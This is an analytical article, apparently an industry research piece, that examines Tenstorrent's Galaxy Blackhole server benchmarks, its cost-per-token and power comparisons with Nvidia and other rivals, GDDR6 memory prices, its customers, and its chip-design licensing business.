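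The third figure, up to 300 tokens a second on a "four-node setup", comes from Particle.news' *Tenstorrent Launches Galaxy Blackhole Servers and Networked AI Platform*, a summary of press coverage from before the event. The summary notes that Tenstorrent had not disclosed the batch size. The four nodes are probably the four superclusters, or 16 servers, that Tenstorrent describes on its page about language models. Under the bandwidth limits in the previous section, four single servers could reach 300 tokens a second for at most about 11 users.

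It's also unclear how long the users' conversations were. Tenstorrent said in April that the system supports batch sizes from 8 to 64 and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, but didn't say how fast it runs at each combination. The event account gives 350 tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 with 32 users, but no context length. The web page gives the same speed for the newer DeepSeek V3.2 at 100,000 tokens, but no number of users. V3.2 reads only part of a long KV cache, so long conversations should slow it less than they slow R1. These figures therefore don't show that 32 users with 100,000 tokens each would all get 350 tokens a second from R1.

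The four-second wait is for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Tenstorrent compares it with 7.5 seconds on unnamed GPUs. R1 needs about 32 million billion operations to process a prompt that long, roughly three quarters of them for attention. At their rated peak, 16 Galaxies could do that in less than a tenth of a second, so if they took four seconds, they would be using only about 2% of their arithmetic capacity. If a single supercluster of four servers did the work, the figure would be about 9%. Tenstorrent says its prefill makes "high utilization" of compute, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. The cost of serving long prompts depends heavily on how many servers are involved.

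### Faster again in July

Tenstorrent (2026) announced higher speeds at an event in Tokyo two months later. It said DeepSeek-R1 now ran at over 400 tokens a second per user, and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights, ran at 900. The company did not give the number of servers or users, or the length of the prompts, for either result.

The DeepSeek figure is believable. It is about 14% higher than in May and, if the set-up was the same, still only about two thirds of what the servers' memory bandwidth allows. Better software can produce gains this large or larger. Fixstars, an engineering firm that specialises in speeding up software, tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a Tenstorrent workstation. *Optimizing gpt-oss-120b Inference on the Tenstorrent TT-QuietBox* reports that making the multiplication in the model's experts 3.68 times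 as fast raised decode speed by 45.7%. This result from a desktop machine is not direct evidence about a Galaxy, but it suggests that Tenstorrent's software still had plenty of room for improvement.

The Kimi figure is harder to interpret. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion weights per token and DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion, and their designs are similar, so there is no obvious reason for one to run more than twice as fast as the other on the same machines. Tenstorrent may have used more servers, served fewer users, or used smaller weights or speculative decoding, which would have very different effects on cost. Serving half as many users on the same servers makes each token more expensive unless each user's speed doubles, while speculative decoding can make tokens both faster and cheaper.

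Tenstorrent's target is 500 tokens a second on DeepSeek. When it announced its funding round in October, Tenstorrent claimed "industry-leading latency and throughput" but published no new speeds.

### How the rivals compare

The best outside measurements of speed come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services. It sends requests to each provider's public service, measures tokens per second once the first ones arrive, and reports the median over the past 72 hours. Other customers' traffic can lower the measured speeds, a problem a company doesn't have when it tests its own servers.

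In April 2026, just before Tenstorrent's launch, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528 (May '25) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed eight services, none of them Tenstorrent's. With prompts of 10,000 tokens, the cloud company Nebius had the fastest service at 238 tokens a second, followed by Google at 184. Tenstorrent's 350 tokens a second is about 1.5 times Nebius's speed, but Tenstorrent advertises a fourfold advantage over GPUs.

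It gets to four times by comparing 350 tokens a second with 86 on unnamed GPUs at 100,000 tokens of context. Long contexts slow GPUs down, so 86 may fairly describe what customers could buy for such prompts, but GPUs can run DeepSeek models much faster. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that continuously tests inference on real hardware, measured 231 tokens a second per user on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 with prompts of 8,000 tokens. Operators usually run GPUs more slowly than that because it is much cheaper.

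Cerebras has the fastest published result for Kimi K2.6. Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest GPU cloud and 23 times as fast as the median provider, according to VentureBeat (2026). Tenstorrent had claimed in April to be faster than the fastest systems from Groq and Cerebras. In June, Keller told EE Times that Tenstorrent could beat 981 tokens a second with large deployments "at a fraction of the hardware cost". About a week later, Tenstorrent published a result of 900 tokens a second, which is 8% slower, and nobody can check the cost claim without a server count.

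VentureBeat's figures also imply that the fastest GPU cloud ran Kimi at about 146 tokens a second. Tenstorrent said its 900 tokens a second was three times faster than GPUs, which implies a GPU speed of about 300, or 225 if "three times faster" means four times as fast. Both speeds are above 146, so Tenstorrent's comparison, if anything, favored its rivals. It may have used a speed reached in a laboratory that no one sells as a service.

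The highest reported speed comes from Nvidia, which said in August that its Groq-based LPX system had reached 3,400 tokens a second in an Artificial Analysis benchmark, running Google's Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context. Gemma uses all 31 billion of its weights for each token, almost as many as DeepSeek-R1 uses, so the two models need a similar amount of work per token. But at one byte per weight, Gemma takes up 31 gigabytes and fits easily in the SRAM of a single LPX rack, while DeepSeek-R1 is too large to fit. The result shows how fast Groq chips are when a model fits in SRAM, and it can't be compared with Tenstorrent's speeds on models more than 20 times the size.

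| Model | System | Tokens per second per user | Users at once | Prompt or context | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 Galaxies | 350+ | 32 | Not given | Tenstorrent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Galaxies, number not given | 400+ | Not given | Not given | Tenstorrent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Nebius cloud service | 238 | Public service | 10,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 231 | About 26 | 8,000 | SemiAnalysis |
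| Kimi K2.6 | Galaxies, number not given | 900 | Not given | Not given | Tenstorrent |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras CS-3 | 981 | Commercial service | 10,000 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nvidia with Groq LPX | 3,400 | Not given | 100,000 | Artificial Analysis |

The fairest comparison in the table is between the 16 Galaxies and the GB300, because both served about 30 people at once on the same model. But SemiAnalysis used 4-bit weights, which are faster to read, and Tenstorrent hasn't published the precision it used. The Tenstorrent and Cerebras figures are also for the same model as each other, but one comes from a service sold to customers and the other from a press release.

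### Five seconds of video

Tenstorrent described the benchmarks at its launch as "third-party validated". Keller showed a chart from Artificial Analysis at the event. The firm's only Tenstorrent result with a published number is for video.

Unlike language models, most video models start from random noise and refine all the frames together over a series of steps. This takes a lot of arithmetic, which suits a machine whose arithmetic units are mostly idle when it generates text. Tenstorrent worked with Prodia, an online image and video generation service, to run Wan 2.2, an open-weight video model from Alibaba. One supercluster of four Galaxies generated a clip of about five seconds (81 frames at 720p) in 2.4 seconds.

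Artificial Analysis measured 3.5 seconds, according to Futurum, against a previous record of 20.9. That is still six times as fast as the old record, and Prodia's *World's Fastest Wan 2.2* also offers 3.5 seconds to people who want to test the service. The extra second could be the time taken by the rest of Prodia's service, or Artificial Analysis may have tested an earlier version of the software. (Futurum also mentions "a 2.2s video in just 2.4 seconds", which would be slower than real time. It has probably mistaken the model's version number for the length of the clip.)

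Tenstorrent's headline claim is that its system is ten times as fast as leading GPU systems. The chart in Tenstorrent's *10x Faster Real-time High-quality AI Video Generation* lists Prodia's earlier Nvidia service at 23.2 seconds, 9.7 times Tenstorrent's time. But the two systems ran differently labelled versions of Wan 2.2, and the chart doesn't show how many GPUs Prodia used. The other two bars are for a smaller version of Wan and a video model from xAI, so they compare different models as well as different machines.

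Prodia itself makes a more modest claim, that a single Galaxy takes about 7 seconds and is three times as fast as an Nvidia B200. That would put the B200 at about 21 seconds, almost exactly the old record. So one Galaxy appears to account for a threefold improvement, and Tenstorrent got most of the rest by adding three more servers. Using four servers instead of one made the video arrive 2.9 times as fast but raises the hardware cost of each clip by 37%, even though Tenstorrent promises "Lower latency, lower cost" on the same page as its chart.

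In July Tenstorrent added a result for LTX 2.3 Fast, a model that also generates sound and matches lip movements to speech. Galaxy servers made 144 frames at 1080p in about six seconds, which the company called four times faster than GPUs. Again it didn't say how many servers it used or which GPUs it meant.

### What a million tokens costs

Tenstorrent lists a Galaxy at $110,000 and a supercluster of four at $440,000, so 16 Galaxies cost $1.76 million at list price. At 350 tokens a second for each of 32 users, they produce 11,200 tokens a second, or about 353 billion a year if they run continuously. Over four years, the hardware cost comes to $1.25 per million tokens.

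Few services are busy all the time, because demand falls at night and an operator that sells fast answers needs spare capacity so that customers don't wait. At 30% use, the same hardware costs $4.15 per million tokens.

The owner also has to house and power the servers, at a cost that varies widely by location. The table's figures are based on an assumed rent of $150 a month per kilowatt of capacity, with 160 kilowatts reserved, and electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The assumed average draw is 144 kilowatts, plus 30% for cooling. A further, cautious assumption is that idle servers use as much power as busy ones.

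| | Cost per year | Per million tokens at full use | Per million tokens at 30% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, over four years | $440,000 | $1.25 | $4.15 |
| Data centre space | $288,000 | $0.82 | $2.72 |
| Electricity and cooling | $164,000 | $0.46 | $1.55 |
| Total | $892,000 | $2.53 | $8.42 |

Space and power cost slightly more than the servers do because Tenstorrent uses many cheap chips made on an older process, so the list price is only about half the total cost. That total excludes staff, spare parts, storage and financing. Borrowing the purchase price at 8% would add 26 cents per million tokens at full use.

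Vasiljevic gave a figure of $6 per million tokens at the launch event, and said it would still hold at 500 tokens a second. It isn't clear whether this is the price an operator would charge or the operator's cost of running the service, though Futurum calls it the "total cost of ownership". If $6 is the cost, it matches the table at about 42% use, which is a reasonable assumption. If it is the price, an operator would have to keep the servers busy about 42% of the time to break even.

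In April, the cheapest service tracked by Artificial Analysis charged $2.15 per million output tokens from DeepSeek-R1, and two others charged $2.40 and $2.50. One of these services, Novita, ran at only 27 tokens a second. Amr El-Ashmawi of Tenstorrent told GamesBeat that cloud providers earn plenty of revenue but little profit from such commodity tokens, and that the profit is in faster, "premium" ones. That is plausible for AI agents, but a person reading a chatbot's reply has little reason to pay $6 per million tokens, almost three times the lowest price, for the extra speed.

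The calculation is sensitive to the batch size. If the system could sustain 350 tokens a second for each of only eight users, the lowest batch size Tenstorrent mentions, the full-use cost would rise from $2.53 to $10.10. At 64 users it would fall to $1.26, but bandwidth limits make it doubtful that all 64 would still get that speed.

### The cost of reading the prompt

All of these figures assume that the servers do nothing but generate answers, but they also have to spend time on prompts.

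By the table's figures, running 16 Galaxies costs just under 3 cents a second. If all 16 spend four seconds on a 100,000-token prompt, reading it costs 11 cents, or $1.13 per million input tokens. If one supercluster of four can do it in the same time, the cost is 28 cents per million. Tenstorrent hasn't said which is right. The cheapest services in April charged between 50 and 80 cents per million input tokens, so at those prices an operator would lose money on prompts if reading them takes all 16 Galaxies and make money if it takes four.

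Prompts are often much longer than answers, so processing input can become the largest part of the cost. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the operator processes eight million input tokens for every million it generates. That adds $2.26 or $9.05 to the $2.53, for a total of about $5 to $12 per million output tokens, even with the servers busy all the time. The total is likely to be nearer the lower end, because a short prompt takes less work per token than a long one. Agents also tend to send the same long context repeatedly, and an operator that keeps the KV cache from the previous request doesn't have to process that context again.

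### Is it cheaper than Nvidia?

At the launch event, Tenstorrent claimed a cost of about $6 per million tokens, against about $30 for Nvidia's GB300, according to Mujtaba's *Tenstorrent Vows to ‘Crush Everyone’ as Galaxy Blackhole Hits 350 Tokens/s*. The article doesn't give the speed at which the $30 figure applies, and cost per token depends heavily on speed.

SemiAnalysis estimates what a very large cloud company would pay to own and run each Nvidia chip, then divides that by the number of tokens the chip produced in its tests. It counts input and output tokens together. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, there are nine tokens in total for each output token, so charging the whole cost to the output makes it nine times as high:

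| Tokens per second per user | GB300 cost per million total tokens | GB300 cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | $0.05 | $0.46 |
| 162 | $0.12 | $1.07 |
| 231 | $0.60 | $5.42 |

At 93 tokens a second, a GB300 system generates a million output tokens for 46 cents, prompts included. Tenstorrent has published no cost nearly that low. Its servers would also be cheaper per token at lower speeds and with more users, but the company hasn't released such results and says it isn't pursuing that business.

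The GB300 system's cost per token rises about fivefold between 162 and 231 tokens a second, because the system has to serve far fewer users at a time. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, the GB300 and the B300, which has the same generation of GPU in smaller servers, both cost about $6 per million output tokens at 240 tokens a second. Tenstorrent quotes the same price at 350 tokens a second. On these numbers, a buyer would get about one and a half times the speed for the same money, which is a real advantage but much smaller than a fivefold one.

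The $30 claim is reasonable at higher speeds. If the GB300's cost rose fivefold again over the next 69 tokens a second, it would reach about $27 at 300. This is a guess from the trend, since SemiAnalysis's comparison stops well short of 300. But Vasiljevic made essentially the same argument at the launch, saying that Nvidia has a version of DeepSeek that runs at 300 tokens a second but no provider offers it because it would cost too much. A Tenstorrent cost of $5 to $12 would be about two to six times lower than $27. The fivefold advantage may well exist, but only for customers who need speeds that hardly anyone sells on GPUs.

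SemiAnalysis warns that it counts chips differently for systems that do prefill and decode on separate machines, so its figures for those systems may leave out part of the cost. Its cheapest results use 4-bit weights. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports that a B300 using 8-bit weights cost $1.06 per million total tokens, or about $9.50 per million output tokens, at 200 tokens a second. If Tenstorrent used 8-bit weights in its demonstration, this is the fairer comparison, and it favours Tenstorrent.

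Comparisons also depend heavily on which GPU the seller picks. In another set of tests, with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each, SemiAnalysis put Nvidia's GB300 at $1.06 per million total tokens at 136 tokens a second, and the older H200 at $8.57. A company that claims to be four times cheaper than "GPUs" could therefore mean the H200, and still be twice as expensive as the GB300.

SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* gives a cost of 11 cents per million total tokens for Nvidia's GB300 at 50 tokens a second, or about $1 per million output tokens. Tenstorrent's 900 tokens a second on the same model is 18 times as fast, but its cost per token can't be estimated until the company publishes the number of servers and users.

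A GB300 gives more memory bandwidth for the money than a Galaxy. Under the assumptions above, a Galaxy costs about $6.40 an hour to own and run, and SemiAnalysis puts a GB300 chip at $2.31 an hour. A Galaxy therefore costs nearly as much as three GB300s but has the memory bandwidth of two. (A smaller buyer, who might pay $3 an hour to rent a B300, would get about the same bandwidth for the money from either.) If Tenstorrent is still cheaper at 350 tokens a second, it must be because its network lets hundreds of chips work on the same few users while wasting less of their bandwidth. That makes independent tests of the 350 figure, and of the 32 users that go with it, all the more important.

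At the same hourly rates, a five-second clip that takes one Galaxy 7 seconds to generate costs about 1.2 cents. SemiAnalysis puts a B200 at $1.73 an hour, so if Prodia's 21 seconds were on a single B200, the clip cost 1 cent, and if they were on a server with eight, it cost 8 cents. Prodia's page doesn't give the number of GPUs, so its threefold gain in speed could mean anything from a slightly higher cost to a saving of about 85%. For still images, El-Ashmawi told GamesBeat that generating a thousand cost about $20 on GPUs and that Tenstorrent was "driving toward" a target of $4.

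### Power

Justen Aguillon of the data centre company Equinix said at the launch event that Tenstorrent deployments have "two to three times lower power draw" on average. Equinix sells services built on Galaxy servers, and he didn't name the system he was comparing them with.

Sixteen Galaxies draw 128 to 160 kilowatts on average. SemiAnalysis's throughput figures imply that each GB300 chip uses about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the system, or about 153 kilowatts for all 72. The two systems therefore use similar amounts of power, but the Nvidia system has more than twice the memory bandwidth.

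Power per token is a better measure, and El-Ashmawi named tokens per second per watt as one of the figures that matter most to customers. Tenstorrent hasn't published that figure for the May demonstration, but its other numbers give a range. At 11,200 tokens a second, the 16 servers produce 70,000 to 87,500 output tokens a second per megawatt. The GB300 system produces about 56,000 at 231 tokens a second per user, including the work of reading prompts, which the Tenstorrent figure excludes. At 93 tokens a second per user, the GB300 system produces about 657,000.

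Aguillon's claim could therefore be true for very fast answers, where GPUs use power inefficiently. At ordinary chatbot speeds, an operator would need to see Tenstorrent's results with much larger batches before expecting any saving on electricity.

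## Production, customers and licensed designs

Tenstorrent owns no chip factories, and Move the Needle noted that the company's October announcement described no plans to build any. Tenstorrent has to pay its suppliers long before customers pay for the finished machines.

### Months of spending before a sale

A foundry typically needs about three months to turn a blank silicon wafer into 6-nanometre chips. Cutting up the wafer, testing the chips and mounting them in packages can take another month. The server manufacturer then solders the packages and memory to circuit boards, fits the boards into a chassis with power supplies and fans, and runs the machine for days to find faulty parts. After delivery, a business customer often has 30 to 60 days to pay. The whole process can easily take eight months. Tenstorrent doesn't have to buy memory and power supplies as early as wafers, so six months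 is a reasonable guess for the average time between buying a part and being paid for it.

The company doesn't publish what a Galaxy costs to build. If it costs $60,000, a little over half the $110,000 list price, selling 1,000 a year would tie up about $30 million in servers that are unfinished or not yet paid for, and selling 10,000 a year would tie up about $300 million. Customer deposits would reduce both figures, but a company that builds servers still needs more cash as its sales grow.

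Tenstorrent also has to order parts before it knows who will buy the servers. Keller told EE Times in June that it was building 1,000 Galaxy servers and had already sold at least half. Up to 500 therefore had no buyer, which is as much as $30 million of hardware at the assumed cost. Unsold servers are useful when Nvidia's customers face long waits, but they would quickly lose value if demand fell or a better chip came out.

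The new money probably has to pay engineers for several years, since building servers on this scale doesn't require $1.5 billion, which would pay for 25,000 Galaxies at $60,000 each. If Tenstorrent's 1,150 employees cost an average of $200,000 each, the company spends $230 million a year on staff. Selling 1,000 servers at list price would bring in only $50 million more than they cost to build.

Tenstorrent also has to pay for new chips. Keller said in 2024 that the company planned to release an AI processor every two years, and it had begun designing for 2-nanometre production, Fortune reported. A chip on an advanced process can cost tens of millions of dollars before its first sale, for test runs and for masks, the patterned plates that a foundry uses to print the circuits.

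### Who makes the chips

GlobalFoundries made Tenstorrent's first chips. Tenstorrent said in 2024 that TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea would make later ones, but accounts differ on which makes Blackhole. *Tenstorrent Launches BlackHole Dev Products at Tenstorrent Dev Day* (2025), a personal blog post, names TSMC. *Inside the Tenstorrent Chips*, on the blog of the computing vendor GPU.net, names Samsung. TSMC is more likely, because Blackhole is a 6-nanometre chip and 6 nanometres is one of TSMC's mainstream processes, whereas the Samsung process Tenstorrent has used for its processor designs is 4-nanometre.

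Either foundry could easily handle the volume. If a wafer yields 60 working chips, the 32,000 chips in 1,000 Galaxies need about 530 wafers, a very small order for either company. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, the silicon for one server costs about $5,300 before packaging and testing.

An outside manufacturer also helped with the Galaxy server. Tenstorrent labelled the second version an "ODM redesign" in slides from around the start of 2025. An ODM, or original design manufacturer, designs and builds hardware that another company sells under its own name. Using one saves Tenstorrent the cost of an assembly plant, but the ODM takes a share of the profit. GamesBeat reported that the first production servers shipped to a handful of customers in March 2026.

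Unusually, Samsung is a shareholder, a licensee and one of Tenstorrent's foundries. In *Samsung Values Chip Customer Tenstorrent at $2 Billion*, Clark compared its investment with those of Microsoft and Google in AI startups that buy their cloud services. Money that Samsung invests in Tenstorrent can return to it as payment for chips. Sacra warned that problems at Samsung's foundry could delay Tenstorrent's future products and damage its licensing business, since licensees want proof that the same designs work in production.

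### What the memory shortage does to GDDR6

Using GDDR6 spares Tenstorrent from competing with Nvidia for HBM, but in 2026 the HBM shortage spread to almost every kind of DRAM.

HBM and ordinary DRAM are made on the same production lines, as S&P Global (2026) explained in January, so each line that switches to HBM leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM. Analysts then expected Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM to rise 116% in 2026, with much smaller increases for HBM. A few days later, TrendForce (2026), which tracks memory prices, raised its forecast for the first-quarter increase in ordinary DRAM contract prices from 55 to 60% to 90 to 95%.

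This has affected graphics memory because its manufacturing process is similar to that of DDR5, the main memory in PCs and servers. Graphics memory prices kept rising early in the year even though demand from graphics cards had weakened, StorageNewsletter reported. In the second quarter, memory makers were still allocating little factory capacity to it, according to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*. By September, the price of GDDR6 graphics memory had tripled from $2.80 to $8.40 a gigabyte, according to a Korean press report cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s DLSS 5 Could Boost Graphics DRAM Demand* (2026).

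A Galaxy has 1,024 gigabytes of GDDR6 beside its Blackhole chips:

| | At $2.80 a gigabyte | At $8.40 a gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 for one Galaxy | $2,900 | $8,600 |
| GDDR6 for 1,000 Galaxies | $2.9 million | $8.6 million |
| Share of the list price | 2.6% | 7.8% |

On these figures, the memory in a server used to cost about half as much as the silicon and now costs 60% more. But the increase is only about 5% of the server's list price, so Tenstorrent could absorb it or pass it on without changing much. Nvidia has told its largest customers that many of its AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of memory prices, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026). If Tenstorrent raised its own prices by 5%, it would still come out slightly ahead. (The Galaxy's AMD processor needs ordinary memory and storage too, which have also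 become more expensive.)

Tenstorrent may find it harder to get enough memory than to pay for it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's GDDR6, and in a shortage they tend to supply their biggest customers first, a group that doesn't include Tenstorrent. Its 1,000 servers need about as much memory as 128,000 gaming cards with 8 gigabytes each, while manufacturers sell tens of millions of cards a year. The memory makers could easily fill such a small order, but they could just as easily postpone it.

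The shortage of GDDR6 could ease sooner than that of other memory. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, reported around the middle of the year that weak notebook sales had cut demand for GDDR6. TrendForce's September article suggested that demand could rise, because Nvidia's latest graphics software needs more memory in gaming PCs. The cash from the October round lets Tenstorrent buy memory well ahead of time.

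Sandisk's investment doesn't solve this problem, because the flash memory Sandisk makes is much too slow to replace GDDR6. Flash keeps data when the power is off, and Tenstorrent needs some for storage in its servers, but neither company has announced a supply agreement.

### How much has Tenstorrent sold?

Tenstorrent doesn't publish its revenue. Its October announcement gives no orders or deliveries either, so the best figures are still the ones Keller gave in June and the company's July statement about its largest customer. At list price, they come to this:

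| | Galaxy servers | Value at list price |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single order after the May launch | 96 | $10.6 million |
| Installed by ai&, the largest customer | over 120 | $13.2 million |
| Sold by June, out of those in production | at least 500 | $55 million |
| In production in June | 1,000 | $110 million |
| What $1.5 billion would buy | about 13,600 | $1.5 billion |

The list price is a starting price, so some configurations cost more, while large buyers usually negotiate discounts, but neither is likely to change the scale of these figures. The Series E investors invested almost 14 times the value of all the servers in production, and the $6.2 billion valuation is 56 times that value.

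These multiples can't be compared with an ordinary ratio of valuation to annual sales, because Keller didn't say how long the 1,000 servers would take to build or deliver. If Tenstorrent builds and sells that many every three months, server sales would bring in $440 million a year. If they are a full year's output, server sales would bring in $110 million. Licensing revenue would be additional in either case. An investor willing to pay ten times annual revenue would need revenue of $620 million a year to justify the valuation, equivalent to sales of about 5,600 Galaxy servers without any licensing revenue.

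Keller also said that some buyers with $100 million orders at Nvidia had taken "a $20 million Tenstorrent machine" because Nvidia couldn't ship for a year. At list price, $20 million buys about 180 Galaxies, nearly twice the largest order he mentioned in the same interview, which was for 96. The buyers may also have paid for storage, installation and support, or Keller may have been giving a rough idea of the price difference. The order for 96 is more specific and a better guide to what a large customer was buying.

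The only published total for Tenstorrent's sales comes from Fortune, which reported that the company had signed contracts worth nearly $150 million over its whole history by December 2024. Contract value isn't the same as revenue, because customers may pay over several years and some payments may depend on work Tenstorrent hadn't yet done. The total also dates from well before the Blackhole Galaxy went on sale, so it can't be added to the server orders to estimate annual sales.

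Tenstorrent had ten customers with Galaxies on site in June. Keller said they were past the proof-of-concept stage, in which a customer tests a few machines before deciding whether to buy more, and that some were starting to place follow-on orders. He wanted "10 happy customers, and then 20, and then 30". The plan is sensible for a young hardware company, but Tenstorrent was still at an early stage for a company worth $6.2 billion.

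### Where the servers are going

The largest customer is ai&, a Japanese company that runs data centres, AI models and applications. Tenstorrent (2026) said in July that ai& had deployed more than 120 Galaxies for chatbots, image recognition, document search and further training of existing models. In September the two companies launched JapanFold, a drug discovery service that runs on the same servers, according to Tenstorrent's newsroom.

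Tenstorrent called this the largest installation of "sovereign AI compute in the region". Sovereign AI means computing that a country or company keeps under its own control, usually within its own borders and under its own laws. The claim must depend on a narrow definition of the term, because 120 Galaxies have only about as much memory bandwidth as 240 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, which would be a modest cluster for a cloud company.

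ai& hasn't committed itself to Tenstorrent's chips alone. Its chief executive, David Bennett, said that its platform sends each job to "the silicon best suited to it". Galaxy servers therefore have to keep winning work from whatever other chips ai& installs, which makes it a useful test of Tenstorrent's claims as well as a source of orders.

Tenstorrent said in April that Virtu Financial was using its servers, on Virtu's own premises, to work on AI agents for trading and for automating its operations. Futurum Group described the work as high-frequency trading research. A trading firm has good reasons to keep such models in-house, since its strategies are valuable secrets and slow answers can lose it money.

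Equinix runs data centres in which other companies install their own equipment. It offers Galaxy servers through its Distributed AI Hub, a service for businesses that want to run AI agents without assembling the hardware and software themselves. OrionVM supplies the cloud software and BetterBrain the applications. StorageNewsletter reported that Cirrascale rents out Galaxies as "bare-metal" servers, so each customer uses a whole machine directly instead of sharing it through virtualisation software.

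Another customer, Turiyam, is developing its own inference chips and servers in India. Futurum Group, which calls it "Turium AI", said the company uses Tenstorrent's hardware for sovereign AI and image generation. Turiyam could become a competitor once its chips are ready, or perhaps a licensee.

ai&, Equinix and Cirrascale all sell computing to other businesses. When they buy a Galaxy, they are betting that their own customers will want to use it, and none has published how busy its Galaxies are. A cloud company may buy a few servers just to see whether anyone rents them. If the servers are often idle, there won't be a second order. Futurum Group asked in May whether businesses would actually move their models to Tenstorrent's servers at Equinix and Cirrascale, and no public figures have answered that since.

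### Governments as buyers

Tenstorrent is also pursuing governments and the companies that work for them. By early 2026, it had announced projects in Cyprus, in the Gulf with a partner called Infinia, in the United Arab Emirates with AIREV and in Japan with UnsungFields, according to Sacra. Such customers decide slowly but can place large orders and tend to stay with a supplier. None of these projects has a published order size, so each may be anything from a large installation to a signed statement of intent. Design & Reuse's *Tenstorrent and ConfidentialMind Partner to Deliver Sovereign AI on Open Hardware* announced another such partnership.

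Tenstorrent has been lobbying the Canadian federal government for money to expand its AI infrastructure, support for a proposed large data centre, and contracts for its chips and systems, according to lobbying records cited by McIntyre (2026) in *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts*. In those records, the company presents its technology as a way to reduce Canada's dependence on foreign suppliers. Tenstorrent has an American parent company and moved its headquarters to California three years ago, which slightly weakens that argument, but its large engineering office in Toronto supports it. Export Development Canada, a government-owned lender, invested in the Series D round, so the Canadian state already has a financial interest in the company.

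Open-source software and standard Ethernet let these buyers inspect the code and keep the machines running even if Tenstorrent changes its plans. The buyers would still depend on Tenstorrent for new chips, and on foundries in Taiwan or South Korea to make them.

### How independent is the demand?

Bennett, who co-founded ai&, is a former Tenstorrent executive. He knows the hardware better than most buyers, which may be why ai& ordered so much of it so early. A company run by someone without ties to Tenstorrent might have waited for more evidence, so other customers can infer less from the ai& order than its size suggests.

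If the 500 or more servers that Tenstorrent had sold by June include ai&'s, ai& accounts for a little under a quarter of them. Virtu invested in Series E, but neither company has published the size of Virtu's investment or orders. The largest single order, for 96 Galaxies, came from a buyer outside the United States that Keller didn't name. The order could be an expansion by ai& or unrelated to it.

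Many of the licensees have similar ties. Samsung, LG and Hyundai are all shareholders, and Hyundai's cars could one day use Tenstorrent's designs. This isn't improper, since a customer that depends on a young supplier has good reason to buy a stake in it. AFW Partners, a Korean firm that helped lead Series D, told Bloomberg that it invested after hearing good reports from Korean companies already working with Tenstorrent, including LG. But a shareholder that buys a company's products helps to raise the value of its own shares, so outsiders should give more weight to orders from companies without a stake.

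A stock-market filing would settle some of this. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, though not always by name, and any significant dealings with related parties. Related parties are mainly companies and people that control the company or can strongly influence it. A company run by a former executive doesn't automatically count, so ai& might appear in a filing only as a large customer.

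Buyers who are waiting for Nvidia pose a different risk. Keller's account suggests they had already chosen Nvidia and bought Tenstorrent's servers to fill the gap. Some of them will have less reason to come back once Nvidia can deliver on time. On Keller's figures, the Tenstorrent purchase was a fifth of the size of the Nvidia order, and he didn't say that anyone had cancelled the larger one.

A shortage is still a good time to find first customers. Many companies would never test an unfamiliar chip if they could get the usual one. Those that do test one spend time adapting their software and training their staff, which makes the next order easier. It would be a much better sign for Tenstorrent if these buyers ordered again after their Nvidia servers arrived. Keller mentioned follow-on orders in June but gave no numbers and didn't say what kind of customer placed them.

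Keller told Bloomberg in October that Tenstorrent can also take orders too small to interest its larger rivals. A business that wants four servers for its own building may get little attention from a supplier to the largest cloud companies. This demand should outlast the shortage, although selling to many small customers requires more salespeople and more support per server.

### Selling a design instead of a chip

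Tenstorrent also plans to use the new money to develop the designs it licenses to other chip makers. A licensee receives code that describes the circuits, tools for testing them, and help from Tenstorrent's engineers. It then combines the design with its own circuits and pays a foundry to make the chip.

Sacra's *Tenstorrent expands TAM through IP* describes the usual two-stage business model. The customer first pays for the design, tools and support. If its chip goes into production, it then pays a royalty, normally a small amount per chip sold.

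Suppose a television maker pays $10 million for a design and builds it into a $40 chip, with a royalty of 1.5%, or 60 cents a chip. If the company sells 10 million televisions a year, Tenstorrent earns $6 million a year in royalties for as long as the company keeps using the chip, without having to buy any wafers. At the assumed building cost, Tenstorrent would have to sell 200 Galaxies to match the gross profit from the $10 million fee. But the fee has to pay for the engineers who support the customer and those who designed the processor.

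Royalties from licensed designs arrive late, if at all. A licensee often needs two or three years to design, test and manufacture a chip, and it may cancel the project before then. Chips for cars take even longer, but Sacra points out that they can stay in production for many years, which makes the wait more worthwhile.

Licensing and server sales also help each other. Tenstorrent can show a potential licensee that its Tensix cores already work in servers, and it can spread the cost of designing a core over both businesses. Sacra considers this an advantage over companies that sell only designs. Running both businesses could also cause conflicts, because a licensee might use the designs to build a chip that competes with Tenstorrent's.

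### Ascalon and the right to change it

Ascalon is a central processing unit, or CPU, which runs an operating system and ordinary programs. Tenstorrent (2025) put it on sale in December 2025 and called it the highest-performance RISC-V processor design on the market. The company reported a score of more than 2.3 per gigahertz on the integer part of SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of test programs, and said Ascalon runs at over 2.5 gigahertz on Samsung's 4-nanometre process.

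A score per gigahertz measures how much work a processor does in each clock cycle. Its speed also depends on how many cycles it completes per second, and the fastest processors in phones and PCs now run at more than 4 gigahertz. Ascalon can therefore match a leading processor per cycle and still be much slower. This matters little for many chips, because their designers care more about cost and power.

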